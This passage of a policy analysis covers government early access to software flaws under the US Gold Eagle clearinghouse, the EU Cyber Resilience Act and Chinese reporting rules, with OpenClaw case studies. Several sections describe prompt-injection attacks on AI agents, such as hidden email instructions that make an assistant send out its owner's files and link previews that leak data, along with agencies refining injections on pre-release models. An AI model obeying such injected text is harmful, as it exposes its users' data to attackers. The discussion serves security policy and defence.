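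An institute spokesman told Cybersecurity Dive that automation and AI analyse and rank the reports before delivering them to CERT/CC, the institute's coordination centre. CERT/CC can then contact the maker and arrange publication. Gold Eagle will also look for flaws itself, and a senior White House official said at the launch that it would use closed models, including Mythos, to do so.

AI companies could become Gold Eagle's largest suppliers of reported flaws. The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* reports that Anthropic agreed in June to join the clearinghouse and to give officials advance access to its threat reports. Threat reports describe how attackers operate, which is different from listing unfixed flaws, so this promise alone does not mean that Anthropic sends Gold Eagle every flaw Mythos finds.

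### Who can see a report before the fix

CERT/CC staff see a report first. CISA uses VINCE as its main tool for disclosing flaws. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the White House official said a team of government and industry engineers would then work on the flaws. Gold Eagle is also meant to send validated information to software makers, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The official said administrators were still building a system to share information about the flaws with these groups without leaks.

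The announcement left out several rules that determine how much early access each group gets. *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists among the open questions which infrastructure operators can see the findings, how long they stay inside the programme, and whether a software company that finds a flaw may still warn its own customers. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) adds that the administration did not say which agency would run daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data.

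The NSA's access is the most important gap. The order lists the agency's director among the people to consult when forming the clearinghouse, and the NSA belongs to the Department of War, which helps to manage Gold Eagle. Neither fact proves that NSA staff can open a report in VINCE, but the order doesn't keep them out. The agency's defensive staff protect military networks, so they would have good reason to want access. Once they had a report, only the NSA's internal rules would keep it from the agency's offensive staff.

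Sharing details of unfixed flaws widely increases the risk of a leak. Microsoft's early warning programme came under suspicion after the SharePoint attacks because many companies had received details of a flaw before the patch. Gold Eagle will face the same problem if it tells hundreds of power companies and banks about unfixed flaws. It could reduce the risk by sending them only protective measures until the software's maker has a fix.

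### Does the VEP apply to flaws sent to Gold Eagle?

Executive Order 14409 does not mention the VEP, so the 2017 charter determines the answer, based on where a flaw came from and whether the product's maker knows about it.

| How the government gets the flaw | Does the VEP apply? |
|---|---|
| The maker submits it | No, because the charter treats a flaw the maker knows about as publicly known |
| An outside finder submits it, and the agency intends to tell the maker quickly | No, because the charter exempts such reports |
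| An outside finder submits it, the maker does not know, and an agency wants to keep it | Yes, because the exemption depends on the intention to disclose |
| A government search finds it, and the maker does not know | Yes, on the charter's general wording |

Most submitted flaws are therefore probably outside the VEP, and no board votes on whether an agency may use them before the fix.

Flaws that Gold Eagle finds itself are harder to classify. A flaw the clearinghouse discovers with Mythos should go to the board unless the maker already knows about it, even if a contractor ran the search. The board could not discuss thousands of flaws one by one, so officials may already have made a standing decision to disclose everything the clearinghouse finds. If so, they should publish that decision so that companies know the NSA could not get secret flaws from the searches.

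The order neither authorises nor forbids offensive use of submitted flaws. Its stated purpose is to repair software, and exploiting a reported flaw would go against that purpose. But the order leaves each agency's existing legal powers intact, and the NSA's include foreign espionage.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the main US law on sharing cyber threat information, sets a stronger restriction. Federal agencies may use information that companies share under the act only for listed purposes, such as protecting computer systems, identifying threats and flaws, and dealing with certain serious crimes. Using a reported flaw to spy on a foreign ministry would be hard to justify under that list, but an agency that used one to break into a foreign hacker's server might argue that it was protecting American systems. The restriction applies only if the report qualifies as shared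 under the act, and *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to check whether taking part in Gold Eagle counts as sharing under it.

### A law that keeps almost expiring

The 2015 act also limits the liability of companies that share information, lets competitors cooperate on cybersecurity without breaking antitrust law, and protects companies from regulators who might use the shared information against them. The White House official said at the launch that Gold Eagle depended on the law and that, without renewal, "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

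The law was due to expire on 30 September 2026. At the start of that month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a temporary spending bill would move the date to 11 December. A longer renewal then stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insisted that it include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). By November, banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress to extend the law to 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

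On 23 November the December deadline still stood. Congress had already let the law expire twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A company's lawyers therefore have to plan for a third lapse when deciding whether to send the government an unfixed flaw. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* suggests that contracts with Gold Eagle could provide some protection instead. They could also limit how the government uses a flaw, if companies insisted on it.

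Companies may hesitate to report flaws even with the law in force. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that it was unclear how the government would protect companies that reported flaws, particularly flaws without a fix. He would amend the law to shield companies that report voluntarily from other legal consequences. He is worried about lawsuits and regulators, but a foreign customer might worry more that the maker had given the US government a way into the customer's network.

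### Experts' doubts

A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive asked specialists whether Gold Eagle was needed. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, said "there's no need for the government to step in here". He pointed out that Congress had already given CISA the job of raising awareness of flaws, but the administration had cut the agency's staff and frozen many of its partnerships. He would rebuild CISA instead. CISA had written in a general fact sheet on 14 August that it was helping to run the clearinghouse and expected it to reduce risks to essential software.

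Katie Moussouris was more hopeful, but doubted that Gold Eagle could stop duplicate searches, because "deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent". Researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like and reporting to makers directly. She thought coordinating the government's own scans was a more realistic aim. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, said that checking whether reports are real had become less important, because users of Mythos and similar models had learned to filter out false ones.

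Capacity is a more serious problem. Moussouris said CERT/CC did not have enough analysts for a programme of this size, and Cybersecurity Dive warned that reports could wait weeks or months for review. The institute says software will do much of the sorting. Software helps with duplicates, but somebody still has to find the right maker, explain the flaw and agree on a date, as Japan's growing backlog shows. A long queue would also extend the government's early access, because officials would hold the reports while some makers had not yet heard of the flaws.

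The same queue would attract spies. Moussouris, who had raised this objection to China's two-day rule in 2021, now applied it to VINCE, calling a central store of unpatched flaws "a juicy target for adversaries". Hackers who broke in could steal details of flaws in many products without attacking each maker. The risk depends on how many reports are open at once. Apart from good security, the best protection is therefore to pass reports on quickly and delete the technical details once the maker has them.

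Treasury's role also drew criticism. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which helps explain why the department is in charge, but Moussouris said it wasn't Treasury's job to coordinate the handling of flaws, and that the department lacked the relationships with researchers that CERT/CC and CISA have built. Private groups have started their own projects: Lightwell (IBM and Red Hat), Akrites (the Linux Foundation) and Athena (Chainguard). Lorenc expects that people who find flaws will need a flowchart to know whom to tell and in what order. He thinks few will report to Gold Eagle first, but that it could be useful for flaws that need national coordination.

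Most of the experts saw the most promise in getting patches installed. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting and could tell a small water company which patch to install first, or how to protect a machine it cannot patch. Speed matters even more when there is no patch. Mandiant said in March that patches came an average of seven days after exploits, so operators often need advice on temporary protection.

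Gold Eagle's results so far are hard to judge because there still seem to be no public figures for how many flaws it has received, how many of those makers have fixed, or how long the repairs took. Officials said in July that it was already receiving and checking flaws, but gave no numbers. In August Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". The large patch releases of October and November do not show whether Gold Eagle helped, because Microsoft could have found and fixed the flaws without the clearinghouse.

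### Early access to the models themselves

The order's other provision could reveal far more flaws to the government than Gold Eagle does. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models. The NSA stands to gain the most from these models, and its director decides which ones qualify as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities that the agencies had until 1 August to build.

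Access can start up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which means it can start more than 30 days before public release. If the framework had applied to Mythos Preview, the NSA could have used the model a month before Apple or Microsoft and searched their products for flaws while neither company had an equivalent tool. The government may also help choose those partners, which gives it some influence over who can look for the same flaws.

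The VEP would apply to flaws that the NSA found in this period if the makers did not know of them. The exemption for flaws bought under a non-disclosure agreement should not apply, because the agency would have found these with a borrowed model. But even if nobody objects, the charter's deadlines allow 13 business days before the maker has to be told of a flaw, which is more than half of a 30-day lead. The count begins only when the NSA submits the flaw, so an agency could use a flaw for weeks without ever deciding to keep it secret.

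Such flaws might not stay secret for long, because once the partners receive the model, they can run it on the same code and may find the same flaws. This reduces the value of keeping the flaws secret but also gives an agency a reason to use them quickly. The strongest safeguard would be to give major software makers access to the model at the same time as the government.

The order provides for conditions on confidentiality, security and use, so a developer could try to forbid offensive searches or require the government to tell makers about every flaw it finds. WinBuzzer reports that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has left the rules on access and the approval of targets unresolved. The developer's bargaining power is also limited. Although the order expressly rules out a licensing requirement, The Record reports that Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos that same June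 at the administration's insistence. Officials cited security worries and relented a few weeks later. Anthropic promised to join the clearinghouse just after that dispute, and a company in that position may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request.

Early access also matters for the security of AI agents. An agency that has a model before its release can look for prompt injections that work on it, then use them against the email assistants and coding tools that companies build with it. Some of these attacks will fail because the developer may change the model or its filters before release, but the agency could already have promising methods when the first agents appear.

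Other governments do not necessarily need an American company's permission to search for flaws with AI. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has already found new flaws with Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. An intelligence service can run such a model on its own machines, where no AI company can see what it searches for or how many flaws it finds.

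## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: reporting flaws already under attack

In the United States, companies can choose whether to report an unfixed flaw to Gold Eagle. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) (CRA), a law on the security of hardware and software products, requires makers of software and connected devices to report flaws, but only those that attackers are already using. This duty, set out in Article 14, has applied since 11 September 2026, while most of the law applies from 11 December 2027.

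### What makers must report

The duty falls on manufacturers, which the Act defines as anyone who develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name, even if they give it away. An importer that sells a product under its own brand also counts as the manufacturer, as does a company that substantially modifies someone else's product and puts it on the market.

A flaw is "actively exploited" if there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration does not meet this test, and under the Act's introductory text, makers need not report flaws found in good-faith testing. Published exploit code does not trigger the reporting duty until somebody uses it against a victim. The definition has no severity threshold, so makers must report a minor flaw as quickly as a dangerous one once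 attackers have used it.

Makers report in three stages:

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker learns of the exploitation | The EU countries where the maker knows the product is available |
| Notification | 72 hours after the maker learns of the exploitation | General information about the product, the flaw and the exploit, what users can do, and how sensitive the maker considers the information |
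| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available | A description of the flaw and its severity, any information about the attacker, and details of the fix |

The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines run from the moment the maker learns of the attack, even if it has known about the flaw for months. A maker does not have to report an attack it knew of before 11 September 2026, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must report any attack it discovers after that date, however old the flaw is. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that the duty covers products the maker no longer supports. A maker may therefore have to report an attack on a product it has no duty to repair.

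Article 14 sets no deadline for fixing the flaw. The final report is due only after a fix or other protective measure, so a maker that produces neither never has to send the report. Officials can ask for an interim report.

The maker must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. The act sets no fixed deadline for this, but officials may warn users if the maker fails to do so in good time. This should keep governments from being the only outsiders who know about a reported flaw for long, although warning users also alerts other attackers.

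Makers must also report severe security incidents under the same 24- and 72-hour deadlines, with a final report due a month after the notification. For example, an attacker might slip malicious code into a maker's software update. The product may have had no flaw before, but every customer who installs the update receives the attacker's code.

### How much an intelligence service would gain

China's two-day rule covers flaws that may be known only to the maker. Under the CRA, at least one attacker already knows about the flaw, and the maker is presumably working on a fix. An intelligence service could still use the flaw against other targets before the fix arrives, but this would be risky because somebody has already noticed the attacks and defenders may be looking for more.

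Microsoft said that EchoLeak, the flaw in its Copilot, had affected no customers, so the CRA would not have required a report in the months before the patch, even if it had been in force. A rule like China's would have required one within days.

European officials are also entitled to less detail than their Chinese counterparts. Before a fix exists, the maker has to describe only the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and the full description is not due until the final report.

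A skilled team can still learn where to look from a general description. The European Commission concedes in its rules on delaying reports, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026), that a notification could in rare cases be enough to build an exploit without further research. This might happen if the vulnerable version of a program differs only slightly from an earlier, safe version, because comparing the two would quickly reveal the flaw.

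The reports may be more useful for learning about other countries' hackers than for carrying out attacks. If a foreign group is using a new flaw to break into ministries, a counter-intelligence service would want to know which product to check and what traces to look for. It could use that information defensively even after the flaw is fixed.

The rules work less well if the attacker is an agency of an EU country. Suppose a police force breaks into a suspect's phone through an unknown flaw and the phone's maker notices. The Act does not define "malicious actor", so the maker might not have to report the break-in if it knew that the police were responsible and had legal authority. It would rarely know this, so a cautious maker would report. The report could then reach the government whose police were using the flaw, giving the police time to switch to another method before the maker fixes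 it.

### Who receives a report

The maker files its report on the Single Reporting Platform, a website that ENISA runs. The report goes to a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), a national team that helps organisations deal with attacks, and ENISA gets access at the same time. Each member state designates one CSIRT as its coordinator for reported flaws.

The maker has to report to the CSIRT of the right country, normally the member state where it makes most of its decisions about product security or, if that is unclear, the one where it has the most employees. A maker without an EU establishment uses the country of its authorised representative, then of its importers, distributors or users, in that order. If it chooses the wrong CSIRT, it may have to submit the report again, as Markovic (2026) notes in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited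 vulnerabilities*.

The first CSIRT must then forward the report without delay to the CSIRTs in the other member states where the maker has said the product is available. For a popular AI agent, that could mean all 27 member states. CSIRTs also give product-safety regulators the information they need to enforce the law, and ENISA may share reports with a network of officials who manage large cyber crises. At least 28 bodies could therefore know about an unfixed flaw within days.

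The rules also apply to foreign makers that sell in the EU. An American company might have to tell a European CSIRT about an attack within 24 hours, even if it never tells the US government. A company that sells in both China and the EU may have to report the same flaw to both, although MIIT would normally hear first because its deadline applies whether or not the flaw has been attacked.

### When a CSIRT may delay a report

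The CSIRT that first receives a report may withhold it from other CSIRTs in exceptional circumstances. The Commission adopted detailed conditions for doing so on 11 December 2025 and published them in April 2026.

A CSIRT may delay because of what the report contains, if the security risks of passing it on outweigh the benefits. It must first consider whether restrictions on handling would be enough, such as the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may share information. The Commission's rules also require at least one of the following:

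- The maker expects to have an effective protective measure within 72 hours. If the measure is late, the CSIRT must forward the report anyway.
- The report contains enough information to build an exploit. The CSIRT may wait until a protective measure is available.
- The CSIRT can give the others enough information to protect people without sending the whole report. It sends the rest once a protective measure is available.
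- The CSIRT learned of the flaw while acting as an intermediary between a finder and a maker. It may wait as long as strictly necessary and until those involved agree to disclosure.

Only the first condition has a fixed time limit. In the other cases, a delay could last for weeks or months if the maker is slow to produce a fix.

A CSIRT can also withhold a report from a particular CSIRT that it does not trust to keep the information secret, for example because that team has suffered a break-in, uses outdated software or is very short of resources. This is a sensible precaution, but it requires one country's officials to judge another's competence. Finally, a CSIRT may stop sending reports through the platform if attackers have compromised the platform.

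These delays do not affect ENISA, which still has the full report. The maker can restrict ENISA's access only by stating in its 72-hour notification that one of three "particularly exceptional" circumstances applies:

- As far as anyone knows, attackers have exploited the flaw only in the first CSIRT's own country.
- Spreading the report would probably reveal information whose disclosure would harm that country's essential interests.
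- Spreading the report would create an imminent and high security risk.

ENISA then learns only that the maker has filed a report and raised security grounds, which product the report concerns, and the general nature of the exploit. The first CSIRT keeps the full report until it decides that those grounds no longer apply. If ENISA sees a wider danger to the EU market, the Act lets it recommend, but not order, that the CSIRT share the report.

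This exception comes closest to giving a single European government exclusive early access. The maker has to invoke it, which limits abuse, but a maker would often find it hard to know its government's essential interests unless an official explained them. A government that wanted to keep a report to itself could encourage the maker to invoke the exception. There is no public evidence that any government has done so.

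### The 2023 open letter

Security experts objected to the reporting duty while the EU was negotiating the law. Computer Weekly reported that Article 11 of the draft required software makers to notify ENISA of exploited flaws within 24 hours. On 3 October 2023, a group of experts wrote to the European commissioner Thierry Breton, the Spanish state secretary Carme Artigas Brugal and Nicola Danti, who was steering the law through the European Parliament. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, published their letter as *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023).

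The digital rights group EFF, which joined the letter, counted 56 signatories from organisations including Google, Panasonic and Trend Micro. They warned that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a constantly updated database of unpatched flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Could be Exploited for Surveillance, Experts Warn* reports their fear that governments would use the database for intelligence or surveillance. EFF also argued that telling more people about unpatched flaws makes exploitation more likely.

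The signatories wanted a risk-based approach that considered a flaw's severity, its possible impact and the available protections, according to WinBuzzer's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Paves Way for New Threats* (2023). In a separate letter organised by European Digital Rights, campaigners including the Open Source Initiative (OSI) argued that mandatory disclosure broke with good practice in open-source projects, according to OSI.

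The final law kept the 24-hour deadline, but makers now notify a national CSIRT and ENISA at the same time. This does little to address the fear of misuse and may even have made misuse easier, because a national CSIRT may be closer to its country's intelligence services than an EU agency is.

Other parts of the final text address the experts' concerns better. A CSIRT can delay sharing a dangerous report, and the early warning reveals very little about the flaw. For flaws without a fix, ENISA and the CSIRTs must also set procedures that require strict security protocols and limit sharing to people who need the information. Risk therefore affects how widely officials share a report, but not whether the maker must send one.

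Leaks seem a greater danger than stockpiling. A flaw that attackers are already using is a poor one to stockpile, but its details would be valuable to any criminal who could steal them before the fix. The EU reduces this risk by keeping early warnings brief and restricting how they are shared, but anyone who broke into the reporting platform could still learn which products were under attack.

### Can a CSIRT tell the intelligence services?

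Articles 14 to 17 of the Act, which govern the reports, do not forbid a CSIRT from passing them to an intelligence service. The main restriction is the need-to-know rule for flaws without a fix, but the articles do not list who needs to know. An official could reasonably argue that a counter-intelligence service should hear about a foreign group's attacks, but that service might also have staff who break into foreign systems.

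The Act also leaves national security to the member states, so intelligence agencies' access to reports depends largely on domestic law and on where each country places its CSIRT. A team inside a civilian ministry might need a formal agreement to share a report with an intelligence agency, while a team inside a security agency could have colleagues who handle both vulnerability reports and intelligence work. A CSIRT can use labels such as those in the Traffic Light Protocol to ask a foreign CSIRT not to pass a report on, but it relies on the recipient to comply.

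The CRA's reporting articles do not list the purposes for which officials may use companies' reports, unlike the American law on sharing cyber threat information. They also do not require member states to have a written process like the VEP. This matters less for mandatory reports, because the maker already knows about the flaw and can fix it.

Voluntary reports are a bigger concern. Article 15 lets anyone report any flaw to a CSIRT or ENISA, even if nobody has exploited it. If an outsider reports a flaw that attackers are using, the CSIRT must tell the maker without undue delay. Article 15 sets no such duty for unexploited flaws, which would be far more useful to an intelligence service.

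A CSIRT that follows normal coordinated disclosure would tell the maker anyway, and EU law makes designated CSIRTs trusted intermediaries between finders and makers. But an explicit duty to tell the maker would be better protection than good practice. The rules on delay also apply to voluntary reports, so a CSIRT could sometimes hold one back from its foreign counterparts.

### Which AI agents the Act covers

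The Act covers software supplied in the EU as part of a commercial activity, including its "remote data processing" on distant computers. This processing is covered if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the maker developed, or took responsibility for, the software that does it. Who must report an exploited flaw in an AI agent therefore depends on where the agent runs and who supplies it.

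| Where the flaw is | Who must report it under the CRA |
|---|---|
| An installed agent that a company supplies commercially | The company |
| The maker's own server software, which the installed agent needs to work | The company |
| A model service that an unrelated company developed and runs | Not the agent's maker, if the service falls outside its responsibility |
| An agent that people only use through a website | Normally nobody |
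| A volunteer open-source project without commercial activity | Nobody, unless it has a steward |
| A company's own branded version of an open-source agent | The company |

The duty also covers an agent that a company gives away in order to sell subscriptions or access to a model. The Act treats such an agent as commercial because the company makes money from it. The Act names other signs of commercial activity, such as charging more than cost for support or requiring users' personal data for purposes unrelated to improving the software.

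Many installed agents send each request to a model on the maker's servers. If the maker developed the server software and the agent cannot work without it, that software should count as part of the product. The maker could then have to report an attack that took over users' sessions on the server, even if nothing on the users' computers needed an update. If the agent calls another company's model, it is less clear whether that model counts as part of the product, because the Act excludes cloud services developed outside the maker's responsibility.

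Purely hosted agents are mostly outside the CRA. Commission guidance published in July 2026 distinguishes programs that users obtain and run on their own systems from software they only access remotely, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Under this reading, a chatbot's phone app is a product but its website is not, so a company might have to report an attack through the app under the CRA but not an identical attack through the browser.

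Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, regulates the security of cloud services, including hosted software, from medium-sized and larger providers. An agent with both an installed program and a cloud service could fall under both laws. The industry-focused Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* criticizes the Commission for not resolving this overlap.

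A widely used open-source agent could have an actively exploited flaw that none of its developers has to report. The Act does not apply to people who contribute code to a project they are not responsible for, and it does not treat a project as commercial simply because companies fund it or help write it.

Some open-source projects have a "steward", an organisation such as a foundation that gives sustained support to software intended for commercial use. From 11 December 2027, stewards must report actively exploited flaws to the extent that they are involved in developing the software. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says the Commission did not clarify whether organisations that give only incidental support are exempt.

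Companies that build commercial products on an open-source agent do not get this extra time. A company that sells the agent under its own name must already report when it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it. As in China, governments could therefore learn of a flaw in a free project from a company that packages it, though in Europe only after an attack.

### Prompt injection and the AI Act

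The CRA defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broad enough to cover prompt injection. If criminals used a hidden instruction in an email to make an installed assistant send them its owner's files, the assistant's maker would probably have to report the attack within 24 hours of learning about it.

Makers would still have to decide how many reports to file. ENISA expects one notification for each actively exploited vulnerability, but attackers may use dozens of wordings against the same agent. Makers could reasonably treat these as one flaw if they all exploit the same weakness, such as unsafe handling of email. Counting every wording separately could send CSIRTs a stream of reports that add little, while counting all prompt injection as one flaw could let a single report cover years of very different attacks.

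The deadline for the final report is easier to apply. It falls 14 days after a "corrective or mitigating measure" becomes available, and that measure does not have to solve prompt injection completely. A new filter or a confirmation step for sending files could be enough, even if attackers later found a way round it.

A jailbreak is less likely to require a report. If a user persuades an agent on their own computer to produce forbidden text, nobody has exploited that computer without its owner's permission. A jailbreak that reached someone else's data on the maker's servers would look much more like an ordinary break-in.

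The EU's AI Act, a separate law adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. This duty depends mainly on harm, such as a death, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of fundamental rights. The CRA requires a report when an attacker has exploited a flaw, even if little damage followed.

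An incident can therefore fall under either law, both or neither. If a high-risk agent disrupts a power network by mistake and no attacker is involved, its provider may have to report under the AI Act but have no actively exploited flaw to report under the CRA. If attackers exploit a flaw in an ordinary office assistant to steal a few documents, the CRA applies but the AI Act's reporting duties may not. An attack that makes a high-risk agent cause serious harm could require reports under both laws.

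The CRA and AI Act reporting systems are not designed around a single report. The CRA encourages member states to set up one entry point for several kinds of reporting. It lists NIS2 and the EU's laws on data protection, financial firms' digital security and private communications, but not the AI Act. Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission must publish guidance on how the CRA interacts with other EU legislation. Until the systems are better connected, an AI company may have to report the same attack to different authorities on different schedules.

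### The platform's first three months

The platform opened on 11 September 2026, the day the reporting duty began. Markovic reported that makers using the first version had to type each report into a web form, because their own systems could not submit reports automatically. That version was available only in English. A company's representative could file up to 20 reports before a CSIRT had to verify their connection to the company, so that paperwork would not delay an urgent warning.

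The deadline counter also had a fault. ENISA explained in October that the platform added 48 hours to the time of the early warning instead of counting 72 hours from when the maker learned of the attack. A company that sent its early warning after two hours would see its notification marked late at 50 hours, although it still had 22 hours left. The legal deadline did not change, but companies that reported early received misleading alerts. ENISA planned to correct the counter in a later release.

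ENISA upgraded the platform to version 1.3 on 4 November, according to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. In mid-October the platform still did not accept voluntary reports, which people had to send directly to a national CSIRT. ENISA plans to accept them later. This will make the platform more useful but also more attractive to spies, since it could then hold reports of flaws that no attacker has found.

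ENISA does not seem to have published the number of reports it has received, so it is unclear whether makers are complying, how often CSIRTs delay reports, or whether any reports concern AI agents. The Act requires ENISA to report on trends every 24 months, but the first report is not due until September 2028, and it goes to a group of national officials. Publishing quarterly totals would reveal little to attackers and would help outsiders judge the system much sooner.

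The public can see some of the reported flaws in the European Vulnerability Database, which ENISA also runs. Once a fix or other protective measure is available, the agency adds publicly known flaws that makers have reported, if the maker agrees. Like the American NVD, the database gives governments no early access. It also doesn't show how long officials knew about a flaw before they published it.

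Because ENISA needs the maker's agreement to publish an entry, the database is a weaker record of what governments have learned. A maker could delay or refuse an entry even after fixing the flaw. ENISA asks makers whether and when it can publish, and can help assign a CVE number. Once the CVE record is public, the flaw also appears in the NVD, and governments outside the EU can read about an attack that European officials may have known about for weeks.

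## How flaws in OpenClaw and Claude Code reached the national databases

News coverage of flaws in OpenClaw began about seven months before the EU's reporting duty started, so the early flaws went mainly through Chinese and American systems. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people run on their own computers or on rented servers. It links a language model to messaging services and can act without waiting for its user. Peter Steinberger introduced it in November 2025, and by early February it had more than 100,000 stars (a sign of user interest) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to the Chinese broadcaster CGTN. Claude Code is a commercial coding agent from Anthropic, which restricts use of its products in China.

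### China's warnings about OpenClaw

Researchers at the security firm DepthFirst found one of the first serious flaws in OpenClaw in late January 2026. It let a malicious website steal a user's login token and take full control of the agent after a single click, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. OpenClaw's developers fixed it in version 2026.1.29, shortly before SecurityWeek described it on 3 February. GCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) shows that the CVE record appeared on 1 February, although the university calls the SecurityWeek article the first public disclosure.

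Chinese bodies then issued a series of public warnings:

| Date in 2026 | Body | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | NVDB | Default or badly chosen settings that let outsiders take over an agent or trick it into leaking data |
| 11 March | NVDB | Six "dos" and six "don'ts" for users |
| Mid-March | CNCERT/CC | Weak default settings, prompt injection, malicious add-ons and known flaws |
| 13 March | The Ministry of Public Security's information centre | Installations that anyone on the internet can reach |
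| 2 April | CNNVD | A surge of AI flaws over ten days in late March |

Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) reports that NVDB's March recommendations include official updates, limited internet exposure and minimal permissions. CNCERT/CC also warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand an instruction and permanently delete important files, which could happen without an attack. The Hacker News illustrated the risk of prompt injection with research by the firm PromptArmor. If hostile text made the agent post a specially built link in a messaging app, the app's automatic preview could send private data to the attacker before anyone clicked the link.

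In response to some of these risks, the authorities moved to stop state enterprises and government agencies from running OpenClaw on office computers, and the ban reportedly extended to the families of military personnel. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, passed on CNCERT/CC's warning in *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) on 16 March.

None of the warnings required early access to flaws, since they dealt with settings, general weaknesses and flaws that were already public. They are good evidence that Chinese agencies wanted to protect Chinese users, but they don't rule out stockpiling. Zhao (2026), in *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw*, reported that more than 200,000 active OpenClaw installations were reachable from the internet and only about 23,000 of them were in China. An intelligence service could therefore urge Chinese users to secure their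 agents and still have nearly nine-tenths of the exposed installations left to attack.

CNNVD's bulletin came just after two announcements by Qihoo 360, which said in late March that it had found serious flaws in OpenClaw. Trivium China took the bulletin as a sign of Beijing's continuing worry about the agent.

### Qihoo 360's gateway flaw

On 22 March, the Chinese news site Huanqiu reported that Qihoo 360 had found a zero-day in OpenClaw's gateway, the component that accepts connections from other programs. According to 古 (2026), in *OpenClaw创始人回信确认360独家发现漏洞*, an attacker could bypass the permission check, take control of the gateway and possibly crash the whole system. Steinberger had confirmed the flaw by email, and Qihoo 360 had also reported it to CNVD, which CNCERT/CC runs.

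The article does not give dates for Qihoo 360's report to Steinberger, his reply or the report to CNVD. It describes the CNVD report as 同步 (simultaneous), but does not specify with what. Qihoo 360 may have told CNVD at the same time as Steinberger, or when his confirmation arrived. There is therefore no public evidence that a Chinese body heard before Steinberger did, and no good evidence that it heard afterwards.

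The date of the fix is uncertain too. The closest public match is an OpenClaw advisory of 31 March about the same kind of connection. The gateway accepted unlimited connections from people who had not logged in, so an attacker could use up its capacity and shut out legitimate users. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32068 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) and GitLab's *CVE-2026-41399* (2026) both list 2026.3.28 as the fixed version. But the advisory mentions only this loss of service and credits a researcher at Topsec AlphaLab instead of Qihoo 360.

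Qihoo 360's list from May makes the match more plausible. It includes four flaws in OpenClaw itself: two information leaks, a denial of service and an authorization bypass. The bypass is probably a different flaw in how OpenClaw checked user-approved scripts, because the company describes such a flaw in the same document. The denial of service is therefore the most likely entry for the gateway flaw. If so, the March announcement's claim about taking control was exaggerated. Severity scores for the flaw in the advisory also differ. Positive Technologies shows 5.3 out of 10, while VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.28* gives 8.7.

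OpenClaw's version numbers appear to be release dates, so if the advisory describes Qihoo 360's flaw, the fix came out on about 28 March. CNCERT/CC would by then have known of the flaw for at least six days. That would be a documented case of a Chinese government body having early access, though briefly, to a flaw in an AI agent. Steinberger already knew of the flaw, and anyone who read Huanqiu knew roughly where to look for it. Qihoo 360 took some risk by announcing the flaw, even with few details, because the RMSV limits the publication of unfixed flaws.

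It is also possible that the credited researcher, from Topsec's AlphaLab, heard of the flaw through CNVD. Cary and Del Rosso found Beijing Topsec among the partners that receive information from CNVD, and AlphaLab appears to be part of the same company. Independent discovery seems more likely, because anyone can read OpenClaw's code and many people were searching it that month.

### Twenty-three flaws for CNNVD and CNVD

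The May list comes from the 360 Vulnerability Research Institute's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026), published on the 19th. It covers 23 flaws that the company's AI system found in OpenClaw and ten related products. The institute rated two critical, ten high and eleven medium. It reported all 23 to the makers and to CNNVD and CNVD, and each has a CNNVD number.

This is stronger evidence than the gateway case that a body under the MSS receives reports of flaws in AI agents directly from the people who find them. It still doesn't establish early access, because the institute does not say whether the makers or the databases were told first, or when any flaws were fixed. But the institute removed product names from its detailed examples to prevent misuse, which suggests that some installations, and perhaps some products, were still vulnerable on 19 May. CNNVD had presumably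 received the names.
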